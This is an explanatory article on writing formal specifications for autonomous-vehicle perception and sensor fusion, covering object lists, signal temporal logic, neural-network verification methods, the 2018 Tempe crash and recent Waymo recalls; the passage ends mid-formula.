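# Specifying perception and sensor fusion in autonomous vehicles under changing context and uncertainty

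## What does perception hand to the planner, and what is a formal specification?

Many times a second, an autonomous vehicle's perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. The description includes where other road users are, what they are and how they are moving. The planner uses this description to pick a path and a speed, and it has no other source of information about the traffic.

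Safety engineers want to define a correct description precisely enough for an algorithm to check it. A formal specification states such a requirement in a mathematical language, and engineers have long used formal specifications for computer chips and control software. Perception is harder to specify because what a car has to detect, and how accurately, depends on the context, meaning the features of the situation. For example, a pedestrian behind a motorway barrier matters less than one at a crossing. Every sensor report is also uncertain. Researchers have tried several approaches to these difficulties, and nearly all of them build on the list of objects that perception passes to the planner and on a logic for requirements over time.

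### One pedestrian, from sensor data to object list

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The car's sensors register different things about this person. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, lidar supplies three-dimensional geometry, cameras supply colours and the text on signs, and radar supplies velocity and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. The raw data do not identify any object as a pedestrian. A lidar sweep, for example, is a cloud of points, only a few of which lie on the person.

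*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical modular design, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction and planning, and pass each other bounding boxes (boxes drawn tightly around objects) and trajectories. Autoware, an open-source driving system, publishes its version of this design in enough detail to trace how information about the pedestrian moves from one program to the next.

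Detection comes first. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default detector in version 2.0.0 is a neural network called CenterPoint. It divides the space around the car into cells 0.32 m wide, out to 76.8 m on each side, and proposes objects with a position, a shape, a class and a score. The software keeps only proposals that score at least 0.35, so a pedestrian who scores 0.30 is missing from this detector's output for that frame. A person is only about two cells wide, and Autoware offers an optional second network with 0.16 m cells for small objects within 51.2 m.

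The software can also detect the same pedestrian by starting from the raw lidar points. It removes points that belong to the ground or match the stored map, then groups the remaining points that lie close together. A separate network finds objects in the camera image and marks them with boxes, and each group of lidar points is given the class of the box it falls into. The lidar therefore provides the object's position and the camera provides its class. This is a simple example of sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate of which objects exist, what they are and where they are.

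Most of the fusion in Autoware happens one step later, in the tracker. For each batch of detections, the tracker extrapolates its existing tracks to the time of the new data, matches detections to tracks, corrects the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and opens new ones. This gives the pedestrian a velocity and an identity that lasts from frame to frame. Up to 12 detection channels feed the tracker, and a settings file specifies whether each channel may open a track and whether the tracker uses its size, class and orientation estimates. If one detector misses the pedestrian, the others can maintain the track. If a result never arrives, the tracker extrapolates and still publishes ten times a second. An entry in the list can therefore describe a person whom no sensor detected in the latest frame.

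The last program uses the lanes on the map to predict where each object will go, and the list then goes to the planner. Autoware's *Perception* page gives the exact contents of each entry in the list. The values in the right-hand column are invented.

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code that stays with the object | 117 |
| Existence probability | Confidence that there is an object at all | 0.94 |
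| Class | Labels from a set of twelve, each with a probability | Pedestrian 0.85, bicycle 0.10, unknown 0.05 |
| Position and orientation | Coordinates, with a covariance (a table of how uncertain they are) | 38.6 m ahead, standard deviation 0.3 m |
| Velocity and acceleration | The same, with covariances | 1.4 m/s, towards the lane |
| Shape | Box, cylinder or polygon, with dimensions | Cylinder, 0.6 m across |
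| Predicted paths | Possible future positions, each path with a confidence | Crosses 0.7, turns back 0.3 |

At 50 km/h the car travels about 1.4 m between lists. Autoware also sends the planner all lidar points that are not from the ground, whatever their class, and a grid map of the probability that each cell holds an obstacle. The grid marks cells the sensors cannot see as unknown.

An error in any single field can cause harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, point out that several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system never settled on one class. Without a stable class, the identity and position fields were of little use, and the vehicle could not predict the person's path.

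Some newer systems learn the whole path from sensor data to driving decision. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that several of them leave out the separate perception and prediction steps. Such systems expose no object list that a requirement could refer to. Waymo takes a middle course, with a fusion module that passes learned numerical features to later stages but also produces explicit objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) justifies producing these objects partly by the safety checks they allow during driving.

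### A system, an environment and a property

Formal verification takes three inputs. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) labels them S, a model of the system; E, a model of its environment; and Φ, the property that the system must satisfy in that environment. An algorithm combines S with E and checks the result against Φ. It returns either a proof that every possible behaviour satisfies Φ or a counterexample, which is a run in which Φ fails.

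Their example is automatic emergency braking. A camera sends images to a neural network that detects and classifies objects, and a controller applies the brakes when an object is close. Braking changes the car's motion, which changes the next image, so the parts form a closed loop. The property concerns the whole car and requires that, whenever the car is moving, its distance to any object exceeds a threshold.

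A simplified version with numbers shows how the three inputs interact. Let S be a car that travels at 10 m/s, starts braking half a second after an object comes into view and slows by 5 m/s every second. It covers 5 m before the brakes act and another 10 m while braking, so it stops within 15 m. Let Φ be the braking property with a threshold of 10 m. Suppose first that E contains only stationary objects that come into view at least 30 m away. The smallest possible gap is then 30 − 15 = 15 m, which proves that the car satisfies Φ. If E also allows stationary objects to appear at 20 m, the car can stop 5 m from an object, which violates Φ. The counterexample is the run in which the gap falls below 10 m about 1.1 seconds after the object appears, while the car is still travelling at about 7 m/s.

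Both cases had the same car and property but different assumptions about the environment, and a proof is only as reliable as its assumption. For a road vehicle, the natural source of that assumption is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the makers designed the vehicle to drive itself. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and includes restrictions on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road characteristics. The entry *operational design domain* in an ISO vocabulary gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. EU rules also give the concept legal weight by defining a feature of an automated driving system as an application designed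 specifically for use within an ODD.

An ODD narrows E but does not fully define it. An ODD of "access-controlled freeway, fair weather" excludes most pedestrians, but does not specify how hard the truck ahead may brake or how late a fallen ladder may come into view. Someone still has to quantify both before a verifier can use them.

### "Always", "eventually", "until"

The braking property covers a whole drive, so a yes-or-no test at one instant cannot express it. Temporal logic adds operators for this. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "eventually" requires it to hold at some moment. "Until" joins two conditions. For example, "the car stands still until the crossing is clear" requires the crossing to become clear at some point and the car to stand still up to then.

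The basic version, linear temporal logic, deals only with the order of events. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, adds measured quantities and clock time. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, write the two simpler operators as G ("globally", their word for "always") and F (for "eventually"), each with a time interval attached. G over an interval I holds at time t if the condition inside it is true at every moment of I, counted from t; F needs one such moment. With intervals one can write that whenever a pedestrian is within 20 m, the car is braking within one second. The braking property of Seshia and colleagues becomes:

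`G [ AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ ]`

Here AV is the autonomous vehicle, x_AV and x_env are the positions of the vehicle and the object, and Δ is the threshold. The arrow means "implies". The condition on the left is false when the car is stationary, so the car does not violate the formula if a pedestrian walks up and touches it.

Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving objectives and wrote most of them in this style. One is a G formula requiring the distance to every pedestrian or cyclist on the road to stay above a threshold for the whole drive. Another is an F formula requiring the car to reach its target region.

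STL can also measure by how much a recorded behaviour satisfies or violates a formula. This number is called the robustness, and it is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. If the formula is "the distance is always at least 10 m" and the four readings are 14, 12, 11 and 9 m, subtracting 10 gives margins of 4, 2, 1 and −1. "Always" requires every reading to be at least 10 m, so the robustness is the smallest margin, −1, meaning the car violated the requirement by one metre. "Eventually at least 10 m" requires only one such reading, so its robustness is the largest margin, 4.

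Robustness values need care when compared. Four readings of 9.5 m have a robustness of −0.5, better than the −1 above, even though that car was too close at every reading and the other only once. Adding up the violations reverses the order, with a total of 2 m for the first car and 1 m for the second. Mixed units also cause trouble. In the braking formula, the implication takes the larger of two margins, the one for "not moving" and the one for distance. Suppose "moving" means faster than 0.1 m/s and the car has stopped by the fourth reading. The distance margin there is still −1 m, but the margin for "not moving" is 0.1 m/s, and if the car was travelling at several metres per second before that, the whole formula scores 0.1. That score is a speed, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a margin in metres unless the quantities are first put on a common scale.

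Chang and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They ranked their rules by priority, used them to choose between pairs of recorded trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios, and compared the results with preferences people had already stated. The rules' choices matched those preferences on about 81 percent of pairs. Scoring clearance by the sum of violations instead of the worst one changed only 6 choices. But when they applied the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road to only the car's centre instead of its whole outline, 69 choices changed and agreement fell to about 79 percent. Two formulas for the same legal rule can therefore lead to different choices, even when every position is known.

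### True distance and estimated distance

The ground truth is the actual state of the scene, including the exact position of every object. A simulator has it because it placed the objects, but a car on the road does not. For recorded drives, people approximate the ground truth by labelling the objects in the images and lidar data, and their labels contain mistakes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues found inconsistencies in public driving datasets when they checked the labels as if a perception system had produced them.

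The formula for emergency braking refers to the true distance between the car and the object. The proof in the 30 m case also assumed that braking starts half a second after an object comes into view, which requires perception to find every object in time. But the software has only the distance in the object list. Suppose the true distances are again 14, 12, 11 and 9 m, while the list gives 15, 13, 12 and 10.5 m. A program that evaluates "always at least 10 m" on the list gets a robustness of +0.5 and raises no alarm, although the true value is −1. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, there is no distance to evaluate, and the check passes.

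## Why can “detect every pedestrian” not be written as a formula?

The obvious remedy for a pedestrian missing from the object list is a second requirement, on perception itself: the list must contain every pedestrian near the car. With the "always" operator this seems easy to write:

`G [ a pedestrian is in the scene ⇒ a matching entry is in the object list ]`

A program can check the right-hand side against the list once someone has decided how closely an entry must match. The left-hand side is harder because the neural network receives images, so a verifier needs a mathematical condition that separates images with a pedestrian from images without one. Seshia and colleagues argue that it is "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for any task in which a network imitates human perception.

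Unlike pedestrian detection, the car's emergency-braking task can be written as a formula, which mentions only whether the car is moving and how far it is from other objects. Engineers know exactly what those quantities are. They usually still need to specify perception to verify the whole car against this formula, because proofs about large systems usually become manageable only when the system is split into components, and each component then needs its own specification. Seshia's group had earlier derived conditions on the network's input images from the braking requirement. The group describes these conditions as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, which is less than a specification for the network.

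### What counts as a pedestrian

In 2020 Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, tried to write down the property that a car detects and avoids all pedestrians, and got this far:

`for all x in ?,  Φ?( f(x) )`

Here x is an image, f(x) is the network's output and Φ is the property to prove. The formula should range over realistic road images, but nobody can describe that set. Any grid of colour values is an image, and most such grids are noise. Φ also has a question mark because it depends on the number and positions of the pedestrians in x, which the formula does not contain. A procedure that extracted this information from x without error would already be a perfect perception system.

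A pedestrian is easier to define in words than in a formula. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Under this definition, someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and someone riding it is not, but whether a person standing on the kerb is "within" the road is a matter of judgement. Czarnecki and Salay call this conceptual uncertainty and suggest measuring it by how often human labellers disagree. It also affects the network, because labellers who understand the concept differently will mark the same training image differently. Even if every labeller accepted a definition in words, it would not describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

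Rules capture only part of the concept of a pedestrian, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021). Machine-learning engineers specify it by example instead, with a training set of labelled pedestrians. The examples are enough to train a detector, but they do not determine the right answer for an image outside the set. Specifying by example also conflicts with ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in cars, which implicitly assumes that engineers can specify every function. The literature that Hoss and colleagues review concludes that perception therefore cannot be fully verified and that tests of it are in general incomplete.

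Even a perfect rule for pedestrians would leave their surroundings undefined. Safety researchers call public roads an open context, meaning that no finite model covers every object and relation that could matter. Girard-Satabin and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Trucks and bright skies are both ordinary, but a test designer would have had to think of combining them. Many companies drive large distances to discover situations that nobody has listed, but no amount of driving proves the list complete.

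### Concept and performance

Czarnecki and Salay divide a perception requirement into two parts. The concept specification defines what the system must perceive. For a pedestrian, this includes position, extent, movement and activity, and factors that affect visibility, such as clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The performance specification defines how well the system must perceive these things: from what distance, how soon and with how much uncertainty.

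Nobody can complete the concept specification, for the reasons above. The performance specification consists of ordinary numbers, but no single set of numbers suits every situation. The car in the emergency-braking example stops within 15 m from 10 m/s but needs 50 m from 20 m/s, so a detection range of 30 m is ample at the lower speed and falls 20 m short at the higher one. Requiring 50 m everywhere would not work either, because parked cars on a narrow street may hide a pedestrian until the car is 15 m away, and every perception system would then fail the requirement.

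Safety standards mostly leave these numbers to the manufacturer. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires a manufacturer to support its claim that perception performs acceptably with evidence that includes at least the rates of missed objects and of reported objects that do not exist. According to Hoss and colleagues, however, the standard does not prescribe how to run the tests. An unweighted miss rate also counts a missed pedestrian 10 m ahead in the car's lane the same as one 80 m away behind a barrier.

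### The Tempe crash, second by second

In the Tempe crash of 2018, the sensors on an Uber test car detected the pedestrian in good time. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk, as the car approached at about 72 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. All later classifications came from lidar.

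| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
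| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software tracked her until the crash. The system largely met the requirement if "detect every pedestrian" means that the list must contain some object at her position, but it failed throughout if that object must have the class "pedestrian".

Neither reading identifies the most important fault, which was that the software disregarded an object's earlier positions each time its class changed. It used those positions and the class to predict the object's path, so an object newly classified as a vehicle or bicycle had no history of movement. If the object kept that class, the software generally assumed that it would travel along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no assumed destination, and the software treated it as stationary. As the woman walked across the road, the prediction therefore alternated between a stationary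 object and one travelling along the next lane.

The software assigned no destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only their observed velocity to predict that they would cross, and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. One correct label would therefore not have been enough, and a useful requirement would have had to cover how stable the classification was over time.

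The recorded speeds show how late a correct prediction would still have been useful. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m from the point of collision. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Under those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop, which left 8 m, or 0.4 seconds, for processing. At 1.2 seconds, when the software first placed the pedestrian fully in the car's path, only about 22 m remained.

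Her death had other causes besides perception. Once the software recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do for fear of false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo's emergency braking system was inactive while Uber's system drove. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17.

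After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's class changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the simulation which change would have saved her. A class that keeps changing is much more dangerous when the prediction software discards an object's history than when it keeps it, so engineers can't decide how stable a class must be without knowing which program will use it.

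### Why pixel robustness does not fill the gap

Most research on verifying neural networks has concerned a property that needs no definition of a pedestrian. It is also called robustness, but it is unrelated to the robustness of an STL formula. A network is robust in this sense if small changes to an image leave its answer unchanged. Seshia and colleagues write the version for a single image x as follows:

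`[ μ(δ) < β  and  δ ∈ Δ ]  ⇒  f(x + δ) ∉ T(x)`

Here δ is a change to the pixels, μ measures its size, β is the largest size considered and Δ is the set of permitted changes. T(x) contains the answers that count as wrong for x. If a person has labelled x as showing a pedestrian, T(x) can contain every other class, so the formula requires the right answer, but only for labelled images and their close neighbours. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and β allows each pixel to change by less than 0.01. When the pedestrian takes one step, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat change by far more than that, and the formula no longer applies.

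If the property were extended to all images, any two images that differ by less than β would have to receive the same class. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call this global version intractable to verify, and taken literally it is also undesirable. A photograph of an empty road can be blended, in 200 equal steps, into a photograph of the same road with a pedestrian. No pixel changes by more than 0.005 in any step, so each image must receive the same class as the one before it, and the road with the pedestrian must therefore receive the same class as the empty road. A network that always outputs "no pedestrian" satisfies the property. Seshia and colleagues also give a looser version that requires only similar outputs, but someone then has to define "similar".

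Making the classifier robust around every single frame would not have prevented the confusion in Tempe either, because it could still output "vehicle" for one frame and "bicycle" for the next.

Seshia and colleagues propose comparing scenes instead of pixels. In their notation s describes a scene, including the road users present and their properties, and R turns the description into an image:

`[ s ≈ s′  and  R(s) = x  and  R(s′) = x′ ]  ⇒  f(x) ≈ f(x′)`

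Under semantic robustness, two scenes can count as close if the only change is that a pedestrian stands 10 cm further left, however much the pixels differ. This is a better notion of closeness, but the formula still only compares the network's answers with each other, and both can be wrong. It also doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, although Seshia and colleagues stress that some misclassifications matter more than others. Mistaking a distant pedestrian for a cyclist may not change the car's behaviour, while missing a pedestrian just ahead can be fatal.

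### Human performance as the requirement

People recognise pedestrians without a formula, so their performance could serve as the standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a requirement that a program can check. If people still recognise an object after an image has deteriorated, the network should too.

The experiment tested how well people recognise cars rather than pedestrians. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one contained a car. Some photographs were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as artificial frost, blur or a change in brightness. For each alteration there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

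Hu and colleagues measured the visible deterioration on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost, this was 0.84. A network must therefore be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second requirement concerns only whether the network's answers stay the same, so testing it doesn't require correct labels for the images.

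None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but some failed by much more than others. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed. ResNet50, a widely used network, lost only 0.45 percentage points when the images contained random noise, and the standard deviation of that estimate, 0.61 points, was larger than the loss. A network passed only if its loss plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less, and ResNet50's total was about 1.45 points. ResNet50 failed because the test could not rule out a decline, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated decline.

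The requirement also does not set a minimum accuracy on the original images. In an example that Hu and colleagues use to explain their method, ResNet50 passes even though it classifies only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones correctly. The thresholds also vary with the kind of image. The limit for frost was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.61 on another with much smaller pictures. A carmaker would need new human data for its own cameras and roads, and for pedestrians.

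Human vision is also a poor standard for sensors that work differently. In the recordings from Tempe, the woman becomes visible about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar registered her. By then the car was about 38 m away and could no longer stop within Uber's braking limits. A requirement based on what people can see in those recordings would therefore have applied too late. However, investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than it appears in one of the videos.

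### A simulator as the definition

A simulator does not need to recognise pedestrians, because it puts them in the scene. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to replace the question marks in their formula. Their simulator g takes a list of settings s, which includes the number and positions of the pedestrians, and produces an image g(s). The perception program p must then recover the settings from the image:

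`for all s in S:  ‖ s − p(g(s)) ‖ ≤ ε`

S is the set of all possible settings, and ε is the largest acceptable error. The formula covers every image the simulator could produce, including those nobody has generated. Unlike semantic robustness, it also compares the network's answer with the truth. Engineers can leave out settings that do not matter for driving, such as decorative details, and require only the pedestrians' positions.

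The demonstration was very small. The images were black-and-white grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, and each white pixel represented an obstacle. The network had to output "change direction" whenever a white pixel appeared in the bottom half. For the largest grid, the simulator could produce 19,650 different images, and the network had trained on 500 of them. The automatic solver Z3 proved that the network never missed an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds for the smallest grid, 30 for the middle one and 434 for the largest. A second solver handled the two smaller grids but exceeded the one-hour limit on the largest, and two others solved none of the three.

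Images with millions of pixels are far beyond this method as tested. The test grids also avoid the difficulty that the method is meant to overcome, because an obstacle in them is by definition a white pixel. For a realistic simulator, engineers would have to translate the program that draws pedestrians into logic, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave to future work. Even then, the proof would apply only to the simulator's pedestrians. It would extend to real ones only if the simulated images resembled real images and covered the situations that occur on real roads, and the formula expresses neither condition.

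### A second network as the definition

A network can perhaps learn a condition on images that nobody can write down. In 2020 Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, using a network developed by Audi as a standby for the main system. The network reads camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove that its output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

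The output half of this property is simple arithmetic. The input half, "the road bends to the right", is a condition on images and poses the same difficulty as "there is a pedestrian". Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a small second network, which they call an input property characteriser, to recognise right-hand bends. Its inputs are the values of neurons near the output of the Audi network, which already summarise the image.

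This also makes the proof much smaller, because the verifier can ignore the early layers. It only has to check whether any combination of values in the late layers makes the characteriser report a right-hand bend while the main network suggests steering far left. If none does, the property holds, provided that the characteriser is always correct. To exclude combinations that real images never produce, Cheng and colleagues considered only values within the range seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. A program in the car must then raise a warning whenever a value leaves that range.

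With these assumptions, they proved that the network does not steer far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove the stronger property that it does not steer straight ahead there, and suspect the network itself is the reason. The characteriser did little better than chance at recognising other road users in adjacent lanes. Their explanation is that a network trained to output a path discards information unrelated to that path before it reaches the late layers.

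The proof's weak point is its assumption that the characteriser is always correct. Cheng and colleagues also give a statistical version for a characteriser that makes mistakes. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characteriser misses it, the proof holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on the training images that the characteriser misses. Suppose that a fifth of all images show right-hand bends and the characteriser misses one bend in twenty. Then γ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the guarantee is 99 percent. But that figure includes the images without a bend, where the property holds trivially, and the proof covers only 95 percent of the images with one.

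The method becomes circular for pedestrians, because a characteriser for "there is a pedestrian ahead" is itself a pedestrian detector. Engineers would need to know how often it misses people before they could rely on the proof.

### How engineers work without a definition

Companies still build perception systems, and two interview studies describe how. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held seven interviews with 19 people from five companies. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025. Both studies drew largely on the Swedish car industry and report what people said about their work. Neither measured how often a poor requirement led to a perception error.

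Engineers traditionally start with a requirement for the whole product and break it down into requirements for its parts. One participant in the 2023 study said this was impossible for autonomous vehicles because no set of requirements could capture how such a vehicle should behave. Teams instead begin with a rough set, test the car in simulation and on the road, and revise their expectations as they learn. Scenarios and the ODD partly replace a specification. For example, if a network performs badly at night or in snow, the team can tell from the ODD that it needs more images from those conditions.

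Participants encountered gaps in both the concept and the performance specification. One asked how to tell whether the data on child pedestrians was complete: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" The team could sort the examples by the size of the child in the image or by the surroundings, but had no rule for choosing between such schemes. Another participant asked whether recognising 99 percent of objects was good enough, and whether finding all of them would be enough if half of the reported objects did not exist. Confidentiality prevented the participants from disclosing their companies' actual targets.

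Requirements for the labels are also hard to specify. An engineer may be able to work out how accurately the car must locate other road users without knowing how precisely a labeller must draw the boxes in the training images. That precision depends on how the software uses the labels, so the requirement passes through several teams, and one participant told Habibullah and colleagues that details easily get lost on the way. Some teams require less of each component by using several algorithms and sensors in parallel, since they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

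By 2025, much of the concern was about outdated requirements. Saeeda and Abraham use the term "requirements debt" for the backlog that builds up when teams do not document, check and trace changes. They use "semantic drift" for the way retraining can change what a network does while the written requirement stays the same. A new lidar with a different range or resolution has a similar effect, because the fusion software needs recalibration and the old test results may no longer apply.

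One machine-learning engineer in the study described a rule without absolute targets, under which a new version of the software may be worse at something only if it is better at something more important. A team can apply this rule without defining a pedestrian or fixing an acceptable error rate, but someone still has to decide whether finding more cyclists at night justifies missing more children by day.

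## How does context change what must be perceived?

Where a team's cars drive affects whether it should accept missing more children by day in order to find more cyclists at night. This trade-off would be indefensible outside a primary school but would hardly matter on a motorway that bans both groups. *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines context as the conditions that give meaning to a decision, influence it or constrain it. In its example, a car may need to respond to a pedestrian near the kerb one way at noon and another way at night in heavy rain.

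Context can change which objects a car must perceive. A motorcycle coming up from behind matters more to a car that is about to change lanes than to one staying in its lane. Practitioners told Habibullah and colleagues that cars have to detect different moving objects on highways than in cities. Context can also change how accurately and how early the car must perceive an object, since a wet road lengthens braking distance. Even when the car perceives an object perfectly, the action it must take can depend on the context.

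A collision near a primary school in Santa Monica shows why timing matters. A Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the child suffered minor injuries. In 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given, among other things, how close it was to the school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, though not involved in the collision, made it more likely that a child was hidden from view.

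### A stopped school bus

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. With its lights off and its stop arm folded, the same bus is just a large vehicle at the roadside. Perception therefore has to report both the bus and the state of its signals, and Autoware's object list has no field meant for signal state.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the buses' signals were still active. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and a release dated 20 August changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was obstructing the bus or another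 priority vehicle, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. The corrected version no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped.

These cars had recognised that they should yield to a bus, but the software had two rules that could apply to it and followed the wrong one. A requirement to detect every school bus and its signals would not have prevented this error.

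A later case in Austin did depend on whether the bus's signals were active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a clear morning on 12 January 2026, about two months after the correction. A bus was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software identified the relevant feature of the context and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed it.

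### A closed freeway lane

A car can steer around a single traffic cone, but a row of cones can close a lane. The gaps between the cones are wide enough to drive through, so a car can avoid every cone and still end up among road workers.

In San Francisco, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction by "driving between cones", according to a filing quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. In six events in Phoenix, cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned work zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company suspended freeway driving in May 2026. According to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction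 zones*, it began updating the software on 16 June to detect construction zones and avoid entering them, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" on Route 101, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway permit on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the decision also followed a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over cars that did not stay stopped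 when police directed traffic by hand.

A missed sign and a wrongly ranked hazard need different corrections, although both put the car in the same closed lane. Waymo had also encountered the ranking problem on flooded roads. It states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might detect a lane too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping.

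### Requirements that hold only under a condition

The simplest way to write context into a requirement is to attach a condition:

`scene in C  ⇒  requirement R`

*Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) describes a contextual requirement as a pair of a desired behaviour, R, and the state of the surroundings in which it applies, C. For example, C might be the set of all scenes with a school bus whose stop arm is out, and R might be that the car stays stopped. An operational design domain (ODD) works in the same way for a whole driving function, so if C is the ODD, the manufacturer promises R only inside it.

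The formula is true outside C whatever the car does, just as the braking formula was true for a stationary car. A manufacturer can therefore make a requirement easier to satisfy by narrowing C, so the definition of C deserves as much scrutiny as R. Heyn and colleagues interviewed 13 people from carmakers, suppliers, a research company and the Swedish transport authority about how they define the context. All accepted the definition of an ODD in SAE J3016, and all said there was no standard format for writing one. One participant described deriving the ODD from the intended use of the function. Another started with an ODD, then adjusted both the ODD and the uses until they were compatible. Participants also said that colleagues do not always label assumptions about the context as assumptions.

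Most participants wanted a second, wider domain in which the system performs less well but remains safe. With only one boundary, the guarantee no longer applies once light rain becomes heavy rain, even though the car still has to get off the road.

### Which road users count at a junction

Such a condition still requires someone to list the objects that matter in each context. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) instead derives the list from the car's duties. It defines an object as irrelevant if it cannot limit the safe actions available to the car, whatever happens within the stated uncertainties. The car must perceive all other objects.

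They take the duties from German traffic law, which for example requires a driver to be able to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. The vehicle ahead is irrelevant if the gap is large enough even in the worst case:

`gap > v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)²/2b − v₂²/2A`

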